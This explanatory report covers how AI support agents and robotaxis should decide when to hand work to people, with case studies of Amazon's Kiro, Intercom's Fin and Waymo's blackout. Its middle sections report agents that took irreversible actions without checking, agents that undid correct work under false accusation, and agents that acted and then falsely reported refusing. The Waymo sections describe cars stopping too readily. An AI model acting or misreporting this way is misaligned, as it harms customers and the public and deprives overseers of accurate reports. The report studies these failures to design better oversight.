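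Without the signal, the share of correct decisions fell from 100% to about 84% on the two datasets tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 98%, so the model hands over at any figure in that range, which is nearly always right. If a mistake is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, so the model usually acts on the basis of its invented figure. At that ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

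The training had taught the model to apply the rule, but the model could not supply the accuracy figure that the rule needs. An agent in an outage has the same problem. The company could give it a figure from past records, such as "95% of login complaints have a cause on the user's side". The trained model would multiply the 5% error rate by ten, find that the expected damage from a reset is half that of a handover, and recommend the reset. During the outage it would receive the same figure, do the same correct calculation and be wrong about every customer. The company could supply a correct figure only if it knew the current state of the service.

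The models in this study are small or older, and current ones may well decide better. The tasks were choices between two options based on fixed records, with known costs, and none involved an outage. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a support agent would hand over wrongly. Better models probably also depend on an outside signal.

### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

Software can also require a handover, or block an action, because of something that has happened, whatever the agent's confidence. A support desk might use these triggers:

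| Circumstance | Response |
|---|---|
| An open incident covers the customer's problem | Give the approved wording, and hand over only customers whose problem doesn't fit it |
| Login messages pass the surge threshold | Stop recommending resets, hand over login cases and alert the engineer on duty |
| The status check fails or returns an invalid response | Block any claim that the service is working, and hand over urgent cases |
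| The customer has tried the recommended fix twice | Hand over the conversation |
| The next action is irreversible | Wait for a person's approval |

These triggers fit the cost rule because they supply information that the agent's estimate of p left out. Given a surge of login complaints, the chance that a reset is the right answer drops far below 90%. If the surge alarm takes a minute to go off, the agent gives 33 wrong answers in the outage and 99 in normal hours, and hands over 1,967 cases. The total cost is $16,435, against $14,950 for an agent that always had information about the outage.

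Such triggers are limited because somebody has to think of them in advance. For example, none of those in the table would catch a single odd question in a quiet hour, but low confidence might. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of trigger and hand over when either applies.

Ordinary software should watch for these circumstances, because models often continue even when given a clear reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline or ask in the other. In one pair, for example, a file's label conflicted with the company's register about which version was approved. A model earned credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scored zero, and acting at random could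 score at most 25%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have. The average score also varied with the reason for stopping: 67% when the agent lacked a suitable tool, about 56% when an important tool failed, about 36% when the action was high-stakes, and 28% when the evidence conflicted. Evidence conflicts, for example, when an agent's context holds both "all systems operational" and a customer's report of a server error.

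Some reasons to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of failures of this kind, the agent had already received the warning in a tool result and carried on. Language models generated the tasks and helped score the answers, though three people checked a sample and rated 94% to 98% of it as well designed. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

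### Advice, reversible actions and irreversible actions

The threshold depends on the cost of a mistake, so a company should not use the same one for everything an agent does. With a handover cost of $5, three steps the login agent might take would have these thresholds:

| Step | Assumed cost of a mistake | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the customer to type the password again | $10 | 50% |
| Reset the password | $50 | 90% |
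| Delete the account and its data | $5,000 | 99.9% |

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a chatbot's mistakes are usually visible and recoverable because the user can read the answer and discard it. An agent's actions persist after the conversation, and an early irreversible step can limit every later correction. The agent also tends not to record its assumptions. The paper slightly overstates the contrast with chatbots, because people act on advice too. Customers cancelled their subscriptions after Cursor's bot invented a policy, and an engineer at Amazon followed advice from an outdated wiki.

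A threshold of 99.9% is also nearly impossible to verify. To be 95% sure that an agent errs in fewer than one deletion in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 representative test cases, including outages, without a single mistake. For irreversible actions, a fixed rule requiring a person's approval is more practical than a confidence threshold.

The company then has to decide which actions count as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 for reading to R4 for irreversible actions. They set three conditions for a true undo:

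1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever acted can restore that state without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Changes in live conditions can make an action harder to undo, even after the agent has acted. In experiments with files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. Signing a customer out of all devices is normally easy to reverse because the customer can log in again, but if the agent does this when login is down, the customer stays locked out until the service recovers.

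Sending information to an outsider counts as R4 under this scheme, even if the sender can delete the message. Taken literally, this rule makes every reply to a customer irreversible, and a support agent that needed approval for all R4 actions could not answer any customer by itself. Waghmare and Sufi state that reversibility does not replace a judgment of severity, and a support desk needs to consider both. The classes are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 matched the draft list.

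Models do not seem to distinguish reliably on their own between tasks that change something and tasks that only ask for information. Liu and colleagues found that models declined the first kind about as often (63%) as the second (62%). Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting a contradiction in the rebooking instructions. In a smaller number of runs, an agent carried out the action and then reported that it had refused.

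A gate in the software can prevent some of this damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that were falsely accused of a mistake after doing correct work. The gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, it cut how often agents damaged correct work from about 42% to 12%. A written rule with no gate was almost as effective, at 13%. However, that rule told the agent to look in its workspace for evidence, which existed in these tests but would be missing for a login agent without status information.

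### Amazon's Kiro incident

In December 2025 an AI coding tool was involved in an outage at AWS. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times account of an AWS outage, which four people familiar with the matter described to the newspaper. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", a remark Landymore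 also quotes in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*.

Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to its statement, it affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

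Amazon's replies about the other outage are harder to reconcile. In its statement, the company called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to Landymore, it also told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. These replies could all be true if the incident affected only internal systems.

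Neither side disputes that the permissions were too broad, and Amazon responded by requiring a second person. Whether the cause is called "AI error" or "user error" therefore makes little difference to how a company should prevent a repeat. As Amazon says, another tool with those permissions could have done the same damage. But permissions that are acceptable for an experienced engineer may be too broad for an agent, because the models Liu and colleagues tested were no more careful when an action changed something than when it didn't.

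The accounts do not include what information Kiro had about the system or how confident it was. The deletion may have been an unknown-context error, a failure of skill or a reasonable step that went wrong. A rule that a second person must approve any deletion on a live system would have applied in all three cases, and nobody would have had to estimate the agent's confidence.

### When handover costs more than it saves

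However, an agent that keeps handing over work doesn't save anyone work. If the login company raised its threshold above 94%, the agent would pass on all 1,980 login messages from normal hours to prevent 99 mistakes. Those handovers would cost $9,900 and save $4,950. The higher threshold would pay only if a mistake cost more than $100, 20 times the cost of a handover.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions should mean far fewer interruptions, but how many fewer depends on the definition of "irreversible". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Requiring approval for just those would mean about one interruption in 125 actions. Waghmare and Sufi applied stricter rules to recorded test runs and would have interrupted 1,904 of 8,761 harmless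 actions, or 22%. Their rules also covered actions that people could partly undo, and the test tasks were not typical of everyday use. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions and could not see everything its customers' systems did.

Some people also stop approving every step when the tool lets them. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that good oversight doesn't require approving every action.

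That seems reasonable for work that someone can correct afterwards. It is less reasonable for irreversible actions, because the damage may be done before anyone can interrupt. The data also come mostly from software engineers who were watching their own agent. On a support desk, nobody watches each conversation, and a customer can't tell that the agent has missed an outage.

Agents can also reduce handovers by asking a person a specific question instead of passing on the whole conversation. Anthropic classified 35% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself as offering the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% as seeking approval. A support agent that needs one fact from an engineer could ask for it and keep handling the conversation. In an outage, one answer to "Is login down for everyone?" would settle most of the 2,000 cases.

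### What the person needs to receive

The handover has to include whatever made the software stop the agent, because a person who receives only the conversation has no more information about the outage than the login agent had.

When current products hand a case to a person, they mainly pass on the conversation. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the history and relevant variables, Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full exchange in one email thread. The documentation for these products does not describe testing whether the person understood the case. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes adding partial results, the state of the task when it failed, and an explanation of what the agent was attempting and which trigger stopped it.

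Standard formats such as I-PASS and SBAR tell hospital staff what to cover when they hand over a patient, and their introduction has coincided with fewer medical errors, according to *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes software that combines system records, which are precise but omit intentions and observations, with people's reports, which include these but contain gaps and mistakes. The software marks the source of each fact and keeps any contradictions visible. In 13 simulated handovers, its reports contained much less misinformation than summaries that a language model wrote from the same material, and the researchers estimated that they were about as useful. Nobody took over a task from these reports, so the benefit to the recipient remains untested.

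*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) tested how well the recipient of a handover could continue the work, though the recipient was another agent. The study interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had a successor continue, either from the files alone or with information about the earlier work. The extra information cut the median number of steps the successor needed by 20% to 59%, but improved the share of solved tasks less consistently. The complete log usually helped most, but its median length was 87,000 characters, compared with 10,000 for a prompt with structured notes. A support worker with a customer waiting would not have time to read a log that long, which an agent can read in seconds.

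Handover notes can also lose restrictions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how firm rules weaken as one agent passes work to another. Its source records specify who can resolve the open question, which actions remain forbidden and which fallback is allowed, and a handover should keep all of these. If the login agent's software stopped it at 9:04, before the status page had an entry, the note might contain the following:

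| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer cannot log in and needs an invoice by 10:00 (customer's message, 9:00) |
| Reason for handover | About 100 login messages in the last three minutes, when one is normal (message counter, 9:04) |
| Already done | Reset link sent at 9:00, before the alarm. The reset failed (customer's message, 9:03). |
| Checked | The account is active (account record, 9:03). No incident is listed (status page, 9:04). |
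| Assumed but not checked | The agent assumed at 9:00 that the login service was working |
| Decision needed | The engineer on duty should confirm whether login is down for everyone |
| Forbidden until then | Sending more reset links or changing the account |
| Fallback | Ask the customer to wait and watch the status page, and send the invoice by email if a colleague can verify the customer's identity |

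The note leaves out the agent's guess that the password is to blame. It gives a time for each fact, because "no incident is listed" will be false by 9:10.

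## What happens when many cases are handed over at once

The customer who needs an invoice by 10:00 is one of about 2,000 people who write in during the outage. The $5 cost of a handover was based on somebody being free to take each case. In an outage, so many cases reach the staff together that most have to wait, often until after the engineers have fixed the fault.

### Why agents become uncertain together

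On an ordinary day, an agent hands over cases for mostly unrelated reasons. One customer has a strange invoice, and another wants a refund that the rules don't cover. In an outage, the cases share a reason, and the result is *correlated escalation*. The conversations run on the same model, with the same instructions and the same gap in the context, so whatever leads the agent to hand over one case will probably lead it to hand over many others within minutes.

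When conversations are handed over for a shared reason, the number of handovers varies much more, even if the average stays the same. Suppose each of 2,000 conversations has a 30% chance of ending in a handover. If the chances are independent, the average is 600 and the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 20, so the company can plan for 560 to 640. If there is instead a 30% chance of one event that causes every conversation to be handed over, the average is still 600, but the actual number is either zero or 2,000.

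The shared cause can also be in the agent itself. On February 27, 2026, a fault made Intercom's agent Fin hand over more cases than usual for 48 minutes, according to IsDown's *Fin Performance Degradation* (2026), which copies Intercom's status notice. In June 2025, trouble at an outside supplier of language models slowed Fin and caused errors for about 15 minutes, according to IsDown's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025). Many companies use Fin, so a fault like the one in February can send extra work to many support teams at once.

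### How fast the queue grows

Suppose the login company's rules send 30% of messages to staff who can clear 120 cases an hour. In a normal hour that means six cases, and somebody is nearly always free. In the outage, the backlog grows by

2,000 × 0.30 − 120 = 480 people an hour.

During the outage, the queue grows by eight people a minute and the staff clear two a minute, so a customer who joins t minutes into the outage waits 4t minutes. After 30 minutes, 240 people are waiting, and the next customer to join waits 240 / 2 = 120 minutes, or two hours.

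| Handed over at | People already waiting | Wait | Reaches a person at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:04 | 32 | 16 minutes | 9:20 |
| 9:12 | 96 | 48 minutes | 10:00 |
| 9:30 | 240 | 2 hours | 11:30 |
| 10:00 | 480 | 4 hours | 14:00 |

The customer with the invoice, whose case the software handed over at 9:04, still has 40 minutes to spare. Of the 600 people in the queue, the 480 who join after 9:12 reach a person only when login is working again. From 10:00 the queue shrinks by 114 an hour (120 handled minus the usual six new cases), so it clears at about 14:13. Someone who writes at 11:00 with an unrelated problem waits about three hours.

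The staff can keep up only if the agent hands over at most 6% of messages (120 of 2,000). The surge trigger described earlier, which hands over every login case after the first minute, would give them more than 16 hours of work.

These figures are based on each customer writing only once. Customers who get no reply tend to write again, and each repeat message can become a new case unless the software attaches it to the original case.

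Waiting also makes a handover cost more than $5. If every hour in the queue costs the company $20 in goodwill, a handover at 9:30 costs $45, nearly as much as a wrong password reset. An agent that applied the threshold rule to each case would then recommend the reset, which can't work for anybody, so the company needs options other than a reset or a handover.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

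Driverless taxis produced a queue like this on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also request a confirmation check before it crosses. The car then waits for a remote worker to reply, but the worker does not drive it.

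Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some stood at intersections until somebody answered. Waymo writes that it introduced these confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

The cars were too cautious rather than confidently wrong. They detected the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them, but stopped to check with a remote worker. They resemble the login agent only in that their designers had relied on ordinary conditions, in which remote workers answer promptly.

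Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, at a conference of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid robotaxi services. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the CPUC that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the cars in the rest.

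1,593 is the number of stops, not cars. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, although a summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mentions "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis". Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all 1,593 had been at dark signals, fewer than one crossing in four would have involved a long stop.

City records show that the stopped cars held up emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo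 crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's text message to Waymo's chief executive about the blocked crew.

The emergency services also had to wait. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car in the way |
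| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have no power |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire crew |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the most reports of incidents |

Waymo's and the city's accounts differ in a few places. Waymo's filing describes no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but a car was already blocking firefighters at 2:20. Both statements can be true, since that car may have stopped because of the fire scene. The backlog came later, so it does not explain the stop. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The company writes that it paused the service as officials urged residents to stay off the streets.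 Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called the chief executive to demand the pause, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo has an interest in making the disruption look small, and the city wants stricter rules. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. The city also believes its records miss many incidents, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

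Waymo attributed the problem to the number of requests, though outside experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith had similarly suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone, but he marked this as speculation. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports his view, since Waymo kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged.

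Waymo has since made two changes that resemble a message counter and a context feed. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's director of product management told a March 2 hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

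At the same hearing, Waymo apologised but would not say how many remote workers it has per car or how long the cars had blocked traffic. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge Waymo's staff could handle.

California's regulators said in December that they were looking into the incident, but they do not seem to have published findings on its cause. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo to describe how it protects riders during operational disruptions. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) then approved an expansion of the service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for the safety of the cars on public roads.

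### Fin could reply but not hand over

A queue at least means that cases are reaching people. On April 14, 2026, Fin was unable to hand cases over to people for 40 minutes while it was answering customers.

At 11:18 UTC, a column in a database table reached the largest number it could hold, about 2.1 billion. Fin has to write a record to that table before it replies, so it stopped answering customers in Intercom's US region. Intercom (2026) reports that an alarm went off within minutes and that engineers had found the cause by 11:28. They turned off writes to the table while they prepared a permanent fix, which was supposed to keep both Fin's replies and its handovers working. The replies came back by about 12:20, but the handovers failed until 13:00.

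Intercom does not explain why. The switch also stopped Fin from creating other records that depended on the table, and a handover may have needed one of those. The write-up lists several improvements, including better monitoring of number limits, but no test of whether handovers work with the switch on.

The partial repair was in one respect worse than the complete failure. In the first hour, unanswered conversations stayed in the company's default inbox, where staff could pick them up. In the next 40 minutes, customers could get an answer from Fin but could not reach a person if it didn't help. On the phone, the voice version of Fin ended calls with an error message at the point of handover, according to Intercom's status page (2026). IsDown's *Fin is experiencing issues* (2026), a timestamped copy of that page, shows that Intercom told its customers about the failed handovers at 12:40,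 20 minutes after they began.

Intercom does not say how many conversations were affected, and nothing indicates that Fin's answers were wrong. The incident matters because many safety rules for agents end with "hand over to a person". An agent should send "I have passed this to a colleague" only after the software confirms that the case is in the colleague's queue.

### Four ways to relieve the queue

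The table applies four remedies to the login outage and gives the wait for a customer whom the agent hands over at 9:30.

| Remedy | Wait at 9:30 | New error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | |
| One decision for the whole incident, made at 9:05 | 8 minutes | A wrong decision misleads everyone |
| Priority by harm | Almost none for urgent cases, slightly over 2 hours for the rest | An urgent case in the wrong group waits with the rest |
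| Twice the staff from 9:20 | 55 minutes | Staff who don't know about the outage give the usual advice |
| More authority for the agent, which hands over only 6% | None | The agent answers 480 more messages itself, rightly or wrongly |

In the first remedy, an engineer decides once that login is down for everyone, and the agent gives all affected customers the same answer. It still hands over the cases that don't fit, here 3% of messages. This is by far the most effective remedy because most of the 2,000 messages contain the same question. But a single mistake can also affect many customers. If the engineer wrongly declares the fault over at 9:30, a thousand customers get bad advice in the next half hour. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the decision and renew it, as with the expiry time in an incident record.

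A decision made for the whole incident can also fail to account for local exceptions. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some San Francisco intersections, where drivers had to follow the officer instead of the four-way-stop rule. If a car drives more decisively after receiving notice that the region has no power, it must still be able to detect the officer.

Prioritising cases by harm changes who waits, but it does not shorten the queue. If 5% of the handed-over cases are urgent, or 30 an hour, staff can take these at once and spend the rest of their time on the others. However, the agent has to recognise urgency from a short message. A customer who writes only "can't log in, please help" may have a payment due in ten minutes.

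Harm can also depend on the other cases in the queue. Smith noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free one particular car before the rest could move. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian report on an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes six Waymo cars blocking one intersection and seven blocking another street. A system that treats each request separately would not detect that one car is blocking another. Waymo told the March hearing that it has created a triage-type system for operational problems. Its representative also said there would always be an open line for large-scale events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

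Reserve staff can help in any kind of emergency, even one nobody can explain yet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that robotaxi companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The login company would need five times its usual capacity to stop the queue from growing. Few companies will pay for that in the 99 normal hours, when six handovers arrive. They could instead train people from other departments, who would need a short briefing on the outage before their first case. The reserve staff should also work from a separate site, since Waymo lost power at some of its own buildings.

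Giving the agent more authority empties the queue fastest but can bring back the original error. If the agent tells all 480 additional customers to reset their passwords, the wrong answers cost $24,000. This remedy is safe only when combined with the first, so that the agent has a correct decision to apply. Waymo's change after the blackout combines the two by letting cars cross without asking only after staff have marked the region.

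Waymo's cars have made opposite errors in floods. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven onto flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened their weather-related limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In November, cars in San Francisco stopped at flooded intersections and blocked them. Nobody has shown that the tighter limits caused these stops. But a company that reduces one kind of error should check whether the other has increased, because a count of cars in floodwater would miss those that stopped too readily.

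### What the agent can do when nobody is free

The mildest fallback is a *holding message*, which tells the customer what is happening without settling the problem. At 9:30 the login agent could write:

"We are getting a lot of messages about logging in. I can't tell yet what is wrong, and a colleague would need about two hours to reach you. Please don't reset your password. I will write again by 10:00."

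The software can calculate the two-hour wait from the length of the queue. "A colleague will be with you shortly" would be another confident wrong answer, since it is true in most hours but not in this one. If a holding message promises an update by 10:00 and none arrives, the customer will probably write again and trust the next message less. The software that makes the promise should therefore send the update automatically, even if the update contains nothing new.

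In *read-only operation*, the agent can look things up and explain them but can't change anything. The login agent can't reset passwords or change accounts, but it can still tell a customer when an invoice is due if it can verify who is asking. The agent can do less damage this way, though it may still read out-of-date information and repeat it.

A handover, however, is also a change, because it creates a case or assigns a conversation to somebody. A company that blocks all changes might block handovers too, and something like this may have happened to Fin. The agent should keep its permission to create cases when it loses the others, preferably through a system that doesn't share its database.

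The third fallback is a *safe stop*, in which the agent reaches a stable state and then does nothing more. For software, the hard part is finding such a state. An agent that has cancelled a subscription but not yet issued the refund should either issue the refund or reverse the cancellation before it stops. Developers can mark the points at which a task may stop, so that these steps take effect together or not at all, as in a bank transfer.

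### Why stopping is not always safe

One car waiting at an intersection for ten seconds harms nobody, but waiting becomes dangerous when it lasts 40 minutes, blocks an ambulance, or involves dozens of cars at once.

The J3016 standard, from the engineering body SAE, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters when it can't complete its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should include a minimum requirement for what counts as one. In his view, a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of the standard, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car handles such situations itself. If he is right, the remote workers were part of what made the cars safe, and a shortage of them was a safety fault.

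Cars can also remain on the street after a company suspends its service. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Cars returning to the depot presumably still had to cross dark intersections.

A stop can also become less safe the longer it lasts. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The fireworks had drawn nearly 100,000 people, and the streets were already jammed (Lautier, *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*). Once its battery is empty, a waiting car can no longer move when somebody answers its request, and people have to retrieve it.

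Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. on November 18, after its cars had begun to stall on flooded streets. Five days later, with more storms in the forecast, it paused the service at 4 a.m., before the trouble started. Stopping early gives the cars time to park properly, but people lose the service even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

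When the support agent stops, the customer gets no reply and may try to reset the password without help, or keep guessing passwords until the system locks the account. The agent should at least send a holding message before it stops.

### Rehearsing a fallback

San Francisco had a warning about the hotline six months before the blackout. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. The problem was solved only after the mayor sent a text message. A planned exercise could have revealed the same weakness on a quiet day.

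In its filing, SFMTA asks California to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and test them with public agencies. The tests would include tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario, and road exercises if an agency requests them. The plans would have to grow with the fleet. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his co-authors had proposed compulsory simulations two months before the blackout (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). After the July jams, Lurie asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Lautier lists Lurie's demands, which include moving a stuck car immediately and proving that the cars can cope with large crowds.

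Waymo disagrees, arguing in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in its new rules. The company points to its software changes and its round-the-clock incident team. Those measures may well prevent another jam at dark signals. But the later jams in July and November had other causes, which is a reason to test what happens when many cars need help at once, whatever the cause.

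The login company can rehearse on a copy of its system without involving any customers:

1. Replay 2,000 login messages in an hour, with the status feed switched off, and check that the agent stops recommending resets.
2. Set the database to read-only and hand over a test case. Somebody on the support team has to confirm that it arrived with its notes.
3. Let the staff work through a sample of the cases and time them. The figure of 120 an hour may come from quiet days with simpler questions.
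4. Make the staff unavailable and check that the holding message goes out, with a realistic waiting time and a follow-up.
5. End the outage and check that the agent returns to normal and that nobody remains stuck in the queue.

Companies can easily forget the conversations that stalled during an outage. After another Fin outage, on April 21, 2026, the agent answered new conversations immediately, but Intercom (2026) writes that stalled ones resumed only after the customer sent a new message or an administrator took action. The same faulty change had gone live twice that day, and the automatic monitoring caught it only the first time.

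A rehearsal on a copy of the system can miss problems, because the copy may have different permissions or a separate database that happens to work. The company should also send a few marked test cases through the real handover channel, perhaps once a day. It should repeat the full rehearsal when it changes the agent or gains many customers.
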